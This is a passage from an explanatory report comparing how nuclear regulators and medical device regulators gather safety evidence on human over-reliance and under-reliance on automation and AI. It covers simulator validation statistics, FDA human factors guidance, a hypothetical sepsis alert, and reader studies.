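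Adaptive automation comes closer to fitting the work to the person on duty by taking over more or less of a task as conditions change, for example when the operator's workload rises or performance drops. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found in *Adaptive Automation*, a research review for the NRC, that it generally improved task performance and helped operators understand what the automation was doing. Limited research also suggested that it helped them recognise and recover from automation failures. Such a system could help a struggling operator without anyone having scored her beforehand, but the licensee would need evidence that it reliably detects when she is struggling. O'Hara and Higgins found little guidance on designing or reviewing these systems.

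### Testing crews in a full simulator

The NRC expects a test called integrated system validation near the end of a design project. Trained crews work through normal operations, equipment failures and accidents in a simulator that reproduces the finished control room. Evaluators compare the results with criteria they set beforehand, such as completing an action within the time available. They also measure workload and how well the crew understands the plant's state, which helps explain any failure. ONR places such trials in the commissioning stage and suggests using the data to improve estimates of human reliability.

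Under the NRC's review criteria, participants in a validation should reflect the range of staff who will run the plant, and the company should not use its own designers or choose crews for their known ability. But simulator time is expensive and crews are hard to release from work, so a validation usually involves fewer than ten crews.

The table covers the case where every crew in the sample succeeds at a task. It shows the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence, and the chance that the sample contains no weak crews if 10 percent of all crews are weak.

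| Crews tested, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of having tested no weak crew |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 8 | 31% | 43% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 299 | 1% | almost zero |

Eight successes out of eight cannot support a claim that crews fail less than once in 100 attempts. Running each crew through ten scenarios produces 80 results and much better evidence about the design, but all 80 results still come from only eight crews.

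A small validation is much better at finding a serious design fault. If a confusing display would cause half of all crews to fail, there is a more than 99 percent chance that at least one of eight crews will fail. Evaluators can then study what went wrong and correct the display. The method suits a claim that the control room allows competent crews to succeed, which is weaker than a claim that nearly every crew will. It provides little evidence about over-reliance unless some scenarios include automation that fails or gives wrong advice.

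### Predictions compared with real crews

Human reliability analysts have tested their predictions against crews in simulators. In the International HRA Empirical Study, teams of analysts used different methods to predict how crews would cope with accidents at the Halden research simulator in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators then worked through the accidents in the simulator. One accident was a ruptured tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak into the steam system. The crews had to work out which generator was damaged and isolate it.

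In the ordinary version, isolation took between about 10 and 21 minutes, and 13 of the 14 crews finished within the 20-minute limit. In a harder version, another fault came first and the usual radiation readings were missing. Isolation then took between 20 and 45 minutes, and seven crews exceeded the 25-minute limit.

Missing information clearly made a large difference. But even with the same procedures and the same accident, the slowest crew took about twice as long as the fastest. Each crew attempted the harder version only once, so the results cannot show whether every crew had an even chance of finishing in time or half the crews would always be too slow. A plant could fix the second problem with training much more easily than the first.

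In a later study in the United States, several teams of analysts applied the same method to the same tasks and often reached different answers. Differences between analysts therefore add to the spread around an error probability. Frazer Nash / ONR describes research from 2012 which found that analysts' ratings of the performance shaping factors did not match the conditions operators actually faced, a likely reason for the different answers. It also cites a finding that SPAR-H, a method common in American safety studies, gave optimistic predictions in both the international and the American comparisons.

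One Chinese study described in the same report did look at a recorded trait, experience. Sixty-nine operators rated the complexity of work in a conventional control room and a digital one. Experience made no difference to the ratings for normal operation, but more experienced operators rated emergency work as less complex. This gives a licensee some reason to value experience in an accident. However, the study measured only perceived complexity, and an experienced operator who finds a situation simple may still misread it.

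### Older methods and computer screens

The mismatch between older error data and computer screens was already a concern in 2010, when a study for ONR's predecessor compared three standard methods with published data on people using computer interfaces. It found that the methods' error probabilities were too low by a factor of about ten. In the sparse data, people surprisingly completed whole tasks about ten times more reliably than they performed individual steps on a screen, perhaps because they noticed and corrected their slips.

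ONR later commissioned the consultancy Frazer-Nash to look again. The resulting report (ONR RRR-048) collected 67 error rates from published research.

| Kind of task | Typical error rate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Reading displays, moving between screens, following procedures, operating controls | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.06 |
| Complex, time-limited or team tasks | 0.05 | 0.002 to 0.8 |
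| All 67 error rates | 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.4 |

This range is far wider than the one from 0.001 to 0.009, but it compares tasks in different studies, not different operators. The studies ranged from nuclear simulators to people typing on an on-screen keyboard that kept changing position. The data were also too irregular for a formal margin of error. Three statistical methods produced impossible results, such as an upper limit above 1 for the probability of failure.

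The report concludes that a safety case should not rely on error probabilities that are said to reflect the quality of a computer interface. It recommends that designers search the whole interface for possible errors, remove as many as they can, and then collect error rates from people using the actual system. Until such data exist, it suggests using error probabilities between 0.001 and 0.1 for simple actions on a screen and between 0.1 and 1 for tasks that require thought, such as diagnosis. The lower limit for diagnosis could fall to 0.01 if practical trials showed that the design helped.

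A consultant made these suggestions from limited data, and ONR does not have to adopt them. They would still have made a difference to the UK HPR1000, whose designer tested its risk calculations by setting every human error probability to 1 in 100. That figure is cautious for pressing the right button on a screen but, by the report's standard, optimistic for diagnosing a fault, unless trials have shown that the screens help.

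The report's other main argument is that, with a well-designed interface, the difficulty of the task causes more errors than the display does. This argument relies heavily on an experiment in which 16 licensed American operators answered 36 questions about the state of a plant, using both traditional panels and tablet displays. The type of question affected accuracy more than the type of display, which had no statistically significant effect. But an experiment with 16 people could easily miss a moderate effect, and this one left out moving between screens and operating controls, two of the tasks that computer interfaces change. The operators were also about 20 percent slower with the digital displays, which could reduce a safety margin.

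The report found almost no earlier work on over-reliance. It cites a 2014 paper that listed over-reliance among the problems digital controls might bring, along with errors that operators would find harder to notice and correct. Six years after that paper, the report found no sign that anyone was addressing these problems, and no research on how digital systems create dependence between one operator action and the next.

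### What regulators expect of AI systems

AI adds a further difficulty because the machine's reliability may also be unknown. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), acknowledges that no method exists to quantify how often an AI component will fail. A licensee would therefore struggle to quantify a claim that a person will catch the AI's errors. The regulators suggest instead limiting the harm a failure can cause, for example by using a conventional system to restrict what the AI can do.

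The paper explains why operators might not trust AI in the same way as existing instruments. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and can usually tell when it misbehaves. Many AI systems give no comparable insight into how they reach an output. Some operators may second-guess everything such a system recommends, while others may stop checking because it is usually right, and so no longer be an effective backup. The regulators propose training in how to recognise AI failures, and minimum qualifications for jobs that AI assists. The paper states that it contains neither requirements nor guidance.

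ONR gives more detail in an appendix on assistive systems, which take over or support tasks such as detecting faults and planning a response. It wants licensees to manage operators' trust so that it matches the system's actual reliability, which may vary with conditions. It also asks inspectors to consider what might discourage an operator from "going against the system", such as repeated on-screen warnings or fear of the financial cost. An employer's penalty for overriding the system would be an obvious example. The consultant's report goes further, recommending almost the opposite of the rule Beebe believed she was working under. It says operators should be able to switch off a doubtful system quickly, without needing permission from senior staff who may be absent or poorly informed.

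The two documents differ on how closely people should supervise such a system. Where nuclear safety is at stake, ONR wants a person to start or confirm each action the system recommends, and does not consider it enough that someone could veto the action in time. Frazer Nash / ONR advises against making the operator approve every decision. It would ask for approval only when the system's own uncertainty was too high, provided that operators could easily reverse its actions and always had at least 30 minutes to do so.

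If operators must confirm every action, they have a chance to stop each error, but someone who has approved 500 correct recommendations may barely read the next one. Asking them only when the system is unsure might keep their attention, but it gives them no chance to stop an error the system is confident about. A simulator trial could compare the two arrangements by inserting wrong recommendations, including confident ones, and counting how many the crews caught.

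Regulators have also begun holding "sandbox" exercises, where they discuss possible uses of AI with developers before anyone seeks approval. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) mentions one run by the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. These exercises can show what evidence a regulator would want, but they do not measure how operators behave.

### How much of this anyone has tested

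The warnings about over-reliance on AI draw mainly on other industries. Stein's paper, presented in July 2026 at PSAM, an international conference on risk assessment, concerns the engineers who review safety evidence rather than control-room operators. If an AI tool summarises a thousand-page submission and flags problems, reviewers may assume everything else is sound. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear regulation is limited because few reviewers use such tools yet.

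His strongest numbers come from medicine. In one randomised study, an accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, and chance could explain that difference. This is a warning for designers who expect explanations to prevent over-reliance, including those following ONR's advice that an assistive system should be able to explain its output. However, the clinicians were judging written cases, so the results may not apply to reactor crews. Safety reviews are different again because they can take months, which gives people more time to check but also more time to grow careless.

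Stein recommends that for findings with serious consequences, a qualified reviewer should form a view before seeing the AI's, which would also create the record of first answers that ordinary work lacks. He wants organisations to track how often staff accept the AI's findings and to secretly insert errors to see who notices. The two measures work best together. If reviewers go from rejecting 10 percent of findings to rejecting 5 percent, either the AI has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking, and the inserted errors would help to show which. No nuclear organisation appears to have published results from such a programme.

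At the same conference, Andreas Bye of the Halden project was more optimistic about existing methods. He argued that AI may not create new kinds of human failure, because the person's role matters more than the technology behind the screen, and that reliability methods that begin with the person should still work. He presented no new data, and the evidence that older methods were too optimistic about computer interfaces suggests caution. He also wanted designers to define the operator's role early and to test people and AI together in simulated conditions. Those tests would provide the missing evidence.

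Bye also suggests what he calls a wild idea, an AI adviser that randomly mixes good and bad advice so that operators have to stay alert. This resembles a continuous planted-error test. Operators who knew about it would have a reason to check everything, but in a real accident checking would take time and they might not catch all the bad advice. Using bad advice only in training would avoid that risk.

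### Moving a system to another site

A licensee that buys a system already in use elsewhere may be able to reuse design evidence from the first site's safety case, such as tests showing that people can read the displays. But evidence about the people using the system depends on the crews, staffing levels, procedures and training at the original site, so the new licensee has to show that its own arrangements are equivalent or run new tests. The 16 American operators in the display experiment worked with a simulator of a Finnish plant, and the researchers thought the operators' unfamiliarity with the plant might have affected their error rates.

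With AI, the machine's performance may also change. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a camera system trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building, which a licensee then wants to use in a room containing safety equipment. Different lighting or machinery could make it miss fires it would have caught before. Crews who had learned to trust it in the first building would still trust it in the new room, so the licensee would need to test the system there and then test how operators respond to its new pattern of errors. Approval abroad would not remove this work, since each of the three regulators may want its own assessment.

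Evidence also goes out of date even if the system stays in the same place. British licensees must review the safety of their plants, normally every ten years. If 8 percent of operators leave each year, more than half of the workforce will be new by the next review, and the crews who took part in the original validation may have left. The licensee can use the review to compare its assumptions about staffing, training and workload with what has happened since.

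Ten years is far too long to wait for a review after a change to an AI system. ONR recommends continuing review of how people use assistive systems, partly because operators may lose skills as they come to rely on a good one. Frazer Nash / ONR adds that a system that learns in service should not extend itself to new kinds of fault until someone has formally reviewed the change and shown that operators understand it. The licensee should also be able to undo what the system has learned. Neither document calls for recording how well each operator handles the system's errors, so a review could confirm that the crews as a whole still meet the standard but miss one person who no longer does.

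## How medical device safety evidence covers reliance by users

A company that makes a sepsis alert may sell it to hundreds of hospitals but employs none of the nurses who will respond to it. Unlike a nuclear licensee, it cannot examine or retrain them, or decide who is on shift. Its safety evidence therefore focuses on the product and on whether people like the intended users can use it safely. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews this evidence for many devices before they go on sale.

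A hypothetical alert for emergency departments reads each patient's record, estimates the risk of sepsis, and warns the nurse on screen when the risk passes a threshold. The maker has to work out what the nurse must do with that warning, what mistakes the nurse could make, and whether the design keeps the danger acceptably low.

### From an alert to a list of tasks

The maker starts by describing the intended users, the setting and the purpose of the alert. These descriptions limit what the later evidence can support. If the maker names emergency nurses as the users, a hospital that installs the alert on its surgical wards is relying on evidence about different users in a different setting.

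The next step is the use-related risk analysis, a table of every task users have to do with the device and how each could fail. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), a presentation by two members of FDA's human factors team, sets out the format. A task is critical if performing it wrongly, or not at all, would or could cause serious harm. Here is how the maker of the sepsis alert might fill in one entry for over-reliance and one for under-reliance.

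| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| User task | Examine the patient before acting on an alert | Respond to an alert by examining the patient and calling a physician |
| Possible use error | Nurse accepts a false alert and starts fluids without an examination | Nurse dismisses a correct alert as another false alarm |
| Hazardous situation | Patient with failing kidneys and no infection receives a large volume of fluid | Infection goes untreated for hours |
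| Potential harm | Fluid overload, with fluid in the lungs | Organ failure or death |
| Severity | Serious | Serious |
| Critical task? | Yes | Yes |
| Risk controls | Screen shows kidney disease next to the alert and asks for an examination | Reminder if nobody responds; threshold set to limit false alerts |
| Validation method | Simulated patient with a dialysis catheter and a false alert | Simulated patient with early infection, after several false alerts |

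Fiala and Maiorana list fluid overload among their examples of harm, and Hart feared it for his patient in Nevada.

The over-reliance entry exists only because the maker listed the examination as a task. If the maker had instead written "start the sepsis protocol when an alert appears", a nurse who treated a patient after a false alert would have performed the task correctly, and the mistake would count as a failure of the algorithm. An analysis can miss over-reliance if it assumes the user's job is to follow the output.

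A missing alert is even easier to overlook, because no task begins when the system fails to flag an infected patient. To cover this case, the maker would have to list a task such as "keep watching patients who have no alert", which nurses perform without touching the device.

The format also has no column for how likely an error is. Nuclear analysts estimate a human error probability for each important action, but a device maker classifies a task by the harm an error could cause. Classifying by harm avoids reliance on doubtful numbers and stops a maker from dismissing a deadly error as improbable. But the analysis doesn't show whether one nurse in 5 or one in 500 would accept a false alert.

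Deliberate departures from the instructions are another difficulty. FDA revised its general guidance on human factors in August 2026. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the guidance now defines abnormal use as a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the maker cannot reasonably prevent through the user interface. A nurse who switches off the alert out of spite would fit this definition, but one who ignores it because the last nine warnings were false probably would not, because the maker could have reduced the false warnings. British nuclear inspectors expect licensees to analyse deliberate violations as well as mistakes, which leaves less room to argue about which acts the analysis must cover.

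### Controls that work against each other

For each error, the maker chooses controls. Fiala and Maiorana's examples are design features such as interlocks and fail-safes, the text and layout of the screen, and instructions. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA wants makers to reduce risk through design as far as possible. A line in the manual telling nurses to use clinical judgment would be a weak control, because the nurses who most need it may never read it.

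A control for one entry can increase the risk in the other. Making the nurse record an examination before she can start treatment would catch some false alerts but delay treatment after correct ones. Showing kidney disease beside every alert might encourage some nurses to dismiss correct alerts in kidney patients, who can also get sepsis. A maker who checks each control only against the error it was meant to prevent will not notice this, so the validation test needs both false and correct alerts.

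### What 15 users can show

In the human factors validation test, representative users perform the critical tasks with the final design under realistic conditions. For the sepsis alert, nurses might work a simulated shift with actors or mannequins as patients. The testers watch without helping and afterwards ask about anything that went wrong.

FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommended at least 15 participants, and sometimes more, from each distinct group of users. Citeline's *Human Factors* clarifies that this advice applied to the final test, not to the small studies that makers run during design. According to Emergo by UL, the August 2026 revision kept the core expectations, including tests with representative users from each distinct group. A maker whose alert goes to both nurses and physicians would therefore normally recruit at least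 30 people for the final test.

If a share *p* of users would make an error, the chance that at least one of *n* participants makes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With an error that 10 percent of users would make and 15 participants, this is 1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or 79 percent.

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it with 15 users | Chance of seeing it with 60 users |
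|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 5% | 54% | 95% |
| 10% | 79% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 96% | almost 100% |

Testing a device with 15 users is usually enough to reveal a confusing screen that would mislead one user in five. It will probably miss an error that one user in 100 would make, even though that error could happen every week in a large hospital.

A clean result is also weaker than it looks. If none of the 15 makes the error, the highest true rate still consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is

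1 − 0.05<sup>1/15</sup> ≈ 0.18.

Even though every participant in the test rejected a false alert, up to about 18 percent of users might accept one. Nuclear regulators have the same statistical problem with simulator tests of fewer than ten crews.

These calculations assume that every participant faces a false alert. The test for the over-reliance entry above includes a false alert only because the maker specified one in the validation column.

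Even a test with false alerts reveals little about individual nurses if each sees only one. As with the two plants compared earlier, such a test could not distinguish a population in which every nurse accepts 10 percent of false alerts from one in which a tenth of the nurses accept all of them. If each nurse saw four false alerts, the difference would be obvious, because a nurse in the first population would accept all four only once in 10,000 times. A hospital would ask for a better screen in the first case and retrain particular nurses in the second.

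Splitting users into groups does not solve this. A manufacturer can recruit nurses and physicians separately, or new and experienced staff, but recorded traits like these were little help in identifying which judges or radiologists were skilled. Two nurses with the same job and training go in the same group even if one checks every alert and the other checks none.

### Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

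The validation test has no general pass mark. The maker investigates the cause of each error and near miss and decides whether a design change would reduce the risk. If not, the maker has to argue that the device's benefits outweigh the risk that remains.

Suppose that two of the 15 nurses start fluids after a false alert. One says she did not notice the kidney warning, so the maker can move it and test again. The other says she noticed it but followed the alert because nurses at her hospital face discipline for ignoring alerts, which no change to the screen will fix. The maker might report her answer as a problem with hospital policy, outside its control, and reasonably conclude that its design worked, but the risk at her hospital would be unchanged.

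A maker's submitted conclusion can be broader than such a test supports. In Fiala and Maiorana's sample wording for a simple submission, the maker states that intended users can operate the device "without serious use errors or problems", which reads like a claim about nearly every user. A test of 15 people, each facing one or two false alerts, better supports the weaker claim that the design does not mislead most users.

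### When FDA does not ask for test data

On 29 May 2026, FDA published final guidance on the human factors information device makers should include in marketing submissions. It applies to submissions received from 1 August. According to the official notice, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (Federal Register, 2026), the guidance does not bind FDA or device makers, and makers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The guidance divides submissions into three categories.

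| Category | When it applies | What the maker should submit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A change to a device that leaves its interface, users, uses, setting, training and labelling as they were | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | No critical tasks are new or affected, or there are good reasons why fresh test data are unnecessary | The above, plus descriptions of the users, the interface and known problems, and a detailed justification |
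| 3 | Critical tasks are new or affected, and their risks call for test data | A full report, including the use-related risk analysis and the validation test |

A maker may therefore leave out test data even when the device has critical tasks. It has to consider how safely people have used similar interfaces, how complex the new interface is, and whether existing controls are adequate. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of a new single-use lancet for pricking the skin. The lancet involves critical tasks, but it is simple and closely resembles products that people have used for years, so a written justification is enough. A maker that replaces the plain screen on an infusion pump's programmer with a touchscreen and new icons should submit a new test, because the interface is complex and such devices have a history of use errors.

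Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, calls this the main change from the 2022 draft, under which any new or affected critical task led directly to the third category. She expects manufacturers and FDA to disagree about borderline cases. In her experience, FDA's reviewers want to see human factors results anyway, so a company that leaves them out should be ready to provide them.

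A sepsis alert could be one of those borderline cases. Its interface might be just one message and two buttons, but the decision it calls for is difficult. The guidance describes complex interfaces mainly in terms of programming, monitoring, maintenance and systems with many steps. FDA would have grounds to reject a maker's argument that nurses have clicked on pop-up messages for decades and that its alert is just as simple. At a public meeting in July, recorded in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), Maiorana explained that AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as complex, and that companies deciding whether to submit test data should also consider factors such as the clinical impact of use and users' characteristics.

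One of FDA's examples raises more concern about reliance. A company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the interface unchanged. FDA puts this in the first category, so the company needs only a short statement that the change does not affect human factors. But a change in accuracy can alter whether users should override a system, even if the interface stays the same. In an earlier example, an operator whose overrides had done more good than harm should have started deferring once an update made the system more accurate. The updated lesion software might also start missing a kind of lesion that doctors had learned to leave to it.

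A company that leaves human factors data out of a submission still has to do the human factors work. Fiala told the meeting that the categories determine what a company submits, not how it should design or test the device, and FDA recommends that companies keep their human factors records whether or not they submit them. Lenz thinks inspectors may look at those records more closely as a result. But a company that sees no human factors issue in an algorithm update may have done no new testing for an inspector to review.

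### What FDA's draft on AI devices would add

FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 and had not finalised it by early October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA has made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year that has just begun. The draft shows what FDA is thinking but is not in force, and even the final version would consist of recommendations.

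FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers how people interpret outputs more fully than the general human factors rules do. FDA asks makers to identify who will interpret an output and, where relevant, their qualifications or clinical role. Makers should also explain how the output will enter the clinical workflow and how much more of the work the device automates than current practice does. For the sepsis alert, a maker would have to state whether the warning prompts a nurse to examine the patient or starts a treatment order that she has to cancel. Over-reliance is a greater danger with the treatment order, because it goes ahead if the nurse does nothing.

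Makers should also describe any settings that customers can change, including alert thresholds, and explain who may change them and how the settings might affect users' decisions. The best threshold depends on what users do with the alerts. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and that nurses treat only flagged patients. A low threshold flags 45 of the 50 along with 190 uninfected patients, while a high threshold flags 35 along with 60 uninfected patients. As before, a missed infection counts as 9 units of harm and an unnecessary treatment counts as 1.

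| How nurses respond | Cost with low threshold | Cost with high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every flagged patient | 45 + 190 = 235 | 135 + 60 = 195 |
| Reject 80% of false alerts and no correct ones | 45 + 38 = 83 | 135 + 12 = 147 |

The hospital should choose the high threshold if nurses follow every alert, and the low one if they are good at rejecting false alerts and are allowed to do so. Choosing the low threshold and then forbidding overrides would produce the worst of the four results. A validation test at one threshold is also weak evidence about another. Only 19 percent of alerts would be correct at the low threshold, compared with 37 percent at the high one, so nurses might come to trust alerts less at the low threshold.

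Under the draft, a device's users include the administrators who decide how to deploy it. A maker could take this as a reason to ask whether hospitals will require staff to follow the alert, and to warn hospitals against such a requirement if the evidence assumes that nurses will check the alert. Henry and Forton (2026), who advise companies on human factors, describe the draft's advice on use-related risk, interface design and validation as fairly extensive, and discuss usability in terms of a "Human-AI Team". Makers of imaging tools often measure such a team's performance with a reader study.

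The draft also encourages makers to use a predetermined change control plan, which could make reliance harder to track. Under such a plan, FDA approves specified future changes to the AI in advance, and the maker can then introduce them without another submission. Patients benefit sooner from a better algorithm, but users may not realise that the errors they have learned to watch for have changed. Makers could include a check on users' responses in the plan.

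### Software that avoids device regulation

Some decision software does not go through this process because Congress excluded it from the legal definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, excluded software must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

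FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. It still treats software as a device if its recommendations need an immediate response. Cooley gives a limit of 24 hours as an illustration. The sepsis alert would probably remain a device, since a nurse with an urgent warning has little time to review anything. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease might not be regulated.

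The law thus requires less evidence about a program when it assumes that users can check the program's advice. Suppose a company sells two versions of a program that recommends drugs for high blood pressure. One gives only a recommendation, while the other also lists the patient's relevant results and the guidelines behind the advice. If the second version meets the other conditions, it is not regulated as a device, so FDA requires no risk analysis or validation test from its maker. The exemption exists because a doctor can check the advice, but the maker does not have to show that doctors do check it or that checking helps.

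In a hypothetical case, 100 doctors receive a wrong recommendation from this program, and the information on the screen would reveal the mistake. If 30 of them read it and 24 notice the problem, independent review protects the patients of only those 24, although all 100 could have done it. A test with wrong recommendations could measure this gap, but the exemption removes the regulatory reason to run one. In the randomised study of clinicians that Stein cites, explanations did little to reduce the harm from a biased model, which gives some cause for concern.

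There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Doctors have always used textbooks, calculators and guidelines that no device regulator tested on users, and it would be odd to require a trial for a program that only displays the same guideline. Cooley also objects that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004, published by an aerospace institute. This objection applies more to FDA's choice of citation than to its concern, because more recent evidence exists, including several of the experiments already described.

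In other respects, the 2026 revision relaxed FDA's position. In 2022, FDA wanted exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. It now accepts a single recommendation in some cases and no longer rules out risk scores. A doctor given a list of options has to choose among them, but can accept a single recommendation with a click. The exemption therefore depends more on whether doctors review the basis for the advice.

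A deference rule would undermine the reason for the exemption. The exemption depends on how the maker intends professionals to use the software, but a hospital might later order its staff to follow the recommendations. The product would then have avoided safety testing because professionals were not supposed to rely primarily on it, even though their employer requires them to. The maker's documents could still be accurate about its intentions without describing how anyone actually uses the software.

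### Risk files and safety cases

Most device makers keep their evidence in a risk management file, following the international standard ISO 14971. The file records each hazard, the maker's estimate of the risk, the controls, the evidence that the controls work, and the judgment about what risk remains. The use-related risk analysis fits into this file. A safety case can contain all of this material, but it must also include an argument that the evidence supports its safety claim.

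A complete entry for a false sepsis alert might read: "Control: screen displays kidney disease. Result: 15 of 15 nurses found the information." A safety case would have to claim that nurses will reject unsafe treatment and explain why finding the information is enough to ensure that they do. A reviewer could then object that a nurse may read about the kidney disease and still follow the alert, or that her hospital may not let her refuse.

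FDA has asked for this kind of argument for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids at a programmed rate. Between 2005 and 2009, it received about 56,000 adverse event reports about the pumps, many linked to software faults or confusing interfaces. Its 2014 guidance recommended that makers submit a safety assurance case, another name for a safety case, that connects their claims about the pump to evidence through explicit arguments. FDA has no equivalent recommendation for most other types of device. The pump examples in Fiala and Maiorana's presentation call for human factors reports or justifications, which could be evidence in an assurance case but do not replace one.

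England uses safety cases more widely for health software, through two standards that the National Health Service (NHS) adopted in their present form in 2018. DCB0129 applies to the maker, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software, such as a hospital. Both the maker and the deploying organisation must appoint a clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and produce a clinical safety case report. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, but it still told providers to comply with them in its April 2025 guidance on AI tools that write up consultations.

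Two separate duties suit the problem of reliance better than a single file from the maker. The maker of the sepsis alert knows how often it is wrong, and can test whether nurses understand the screen. The hospital knows how many patients each nurse has, how quickly a physician can come, and whether staff face discipline for an override. A deference rule would be the hospital's choice, so any hazard it created would belong in the hospital's log. For example:

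- Hazard: a nurse gives unsafe fluids after a false alert because the protocol requires them.
- Control: the protocol exempts patients with kidney failure, and any nurse may pause treatment until a physician arrives.
- Evidence: exercises on the ward with false alerts, and a review of a sample of paused treatments.

If the manufacturer's report assumes that nurses will check every alert, and the hospital's protocol contradicts that assumption, the hospital has to notice the conflict. Whether it does depends on how well it carries out its own safety work. The standards do not require a hospital to measure how well each nurse can override the system, and a safety officer could meet the documentation requirements by writing "staff training" beside every hazard.

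Safety cases can also give false confidence. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that work on its safety case had suffered from a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. An explicit argument makes weak claims easier to challenge, but this helps only if someone examines them critically.

### What monitoring after sale records

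A test of 15 users is too small to detect rare errors, so much of the evidence about them has to come from hospitals' use of the device. In the United States, manufacturers must tell FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and hospitals have reporting duties too. These reports work best when a device visibly fails. If sepsis alert software misses a case and a nurse is reassured by the lack of an alert, the result may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and nobody may think to report the software.

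Incident reports also give a distorted picture of overrides. Suppose that nurses dismiss 300 of a hospital's 1,000 sepsis alerts, and that 15 of those 300 patients turn out to have sepsis. The nurses were right in 95 percent of their overrides, which is above the 90 percent needed to justify overriding if a missed infection does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary treatment. Compared with following every alert, their decisions avoided 285 unnecessary treatments and missed 15 infections, a net benefit equivalent to avoiding 150 unnecessary treatments. But the incident file might contain three reports, all about patients who became seriously ill after a nurse dismissed an alert. A manager who read only the file would have good reason to require nurses to follow every alert.

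To avoid this mistake, a hospital needs to record every alert and what staff did in response, and to check whether the staff or the system was right in at least a random sample of cases. It should also check a sample of patients who had no alert. The maker would need the same data from several hospitals to learn whether a problem came from its design or from one employer's rules.

The FDA is interested in better monitoring but has not decided what to require. In 2025, it asked for comments on how to measure AI devices in ordinary use, including what should trigger further assessment. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists human-AI interaction among the topics, along with the design, training and communication that might keep use safe as systems change. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. MedTech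 Dive reported in April 2026 that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, was concerned about models becoming less accurate over time. A maker can detect that kind of drift by comparing outputs with patients' diagnoses, but this comparison would not show whether nurses had noticed the change.

Monitoring may soon have to provide more of the safety evidence. In August 2026, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which can produce different answers to similar questions. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper proposes ranking risk partly by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. It would treat a function that only gives a risk score differently from one that strongly recommends an action. It also suggests evaluating these devices somewhat as hospitals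 assess clinicians, first testing knowledge and safe behaviour, then gathering evidence from realistic or actual clinical use.

One way to gather that evidence is shadow deployment, where the device runs without influencing care. Comparing its outputs with clinicians' independent decisions would show how often they disagree and, once the outcomes are known, who tends to be right. Ordinary use does not provide these independent decisions because clinicians can see the device's output. Shadow deployment would not show how clinicians respond to that output, so the maker would still have to test separately for over-reliance and under-reliance.

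FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). In its discussion paper, FDA acknowledges that some users may be unable to recognise an incorrect output and may rely on it to their detriment. Monitoring that consists mainly of accuracy figures and incident reports could miss those users. FDA is seeking comment on the paper and has not committed to any of these ideas.

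## What reader studies show about differences between clinicians

A validation test with 15 users can show that radiologists understand a device's screen, but not that they diagnose patients more accurately with it. Makers of devices that help interpret medical images usually test accuracy with a reader study, in which many clinicians interpret many cases with and without the device. Because the same clinicians read cases both ways, the study can show how much the benefit varies between them. People outside the company can see those differences only if it publishes them.

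### Reading every case twice

RevealAI-Lung, made by RevealDx, scores how closely a nodule (a small spot on a lung scan) resembles known cancers. FDA cleared it in January 2026, meaning the agency found it substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. In the reader study that RevealDx describes in a summary on FDA's website, ten radiologists rated how likely each of 108 nodules was to be malignant. Each radiologist rated every nodule twice, once with the software's score and once without it, in random order. This produced 2,160 ratings.

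*Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) represents reader studies as grids, with a row for each reader and a column for each case. RevealDx's study was fully crossed, meaning every reader read every case under both conditions. Researchers can also give each reader only some of the cases, which leaves gaps in the grid. This reduces each reader's work but requires more cases for the same precision.

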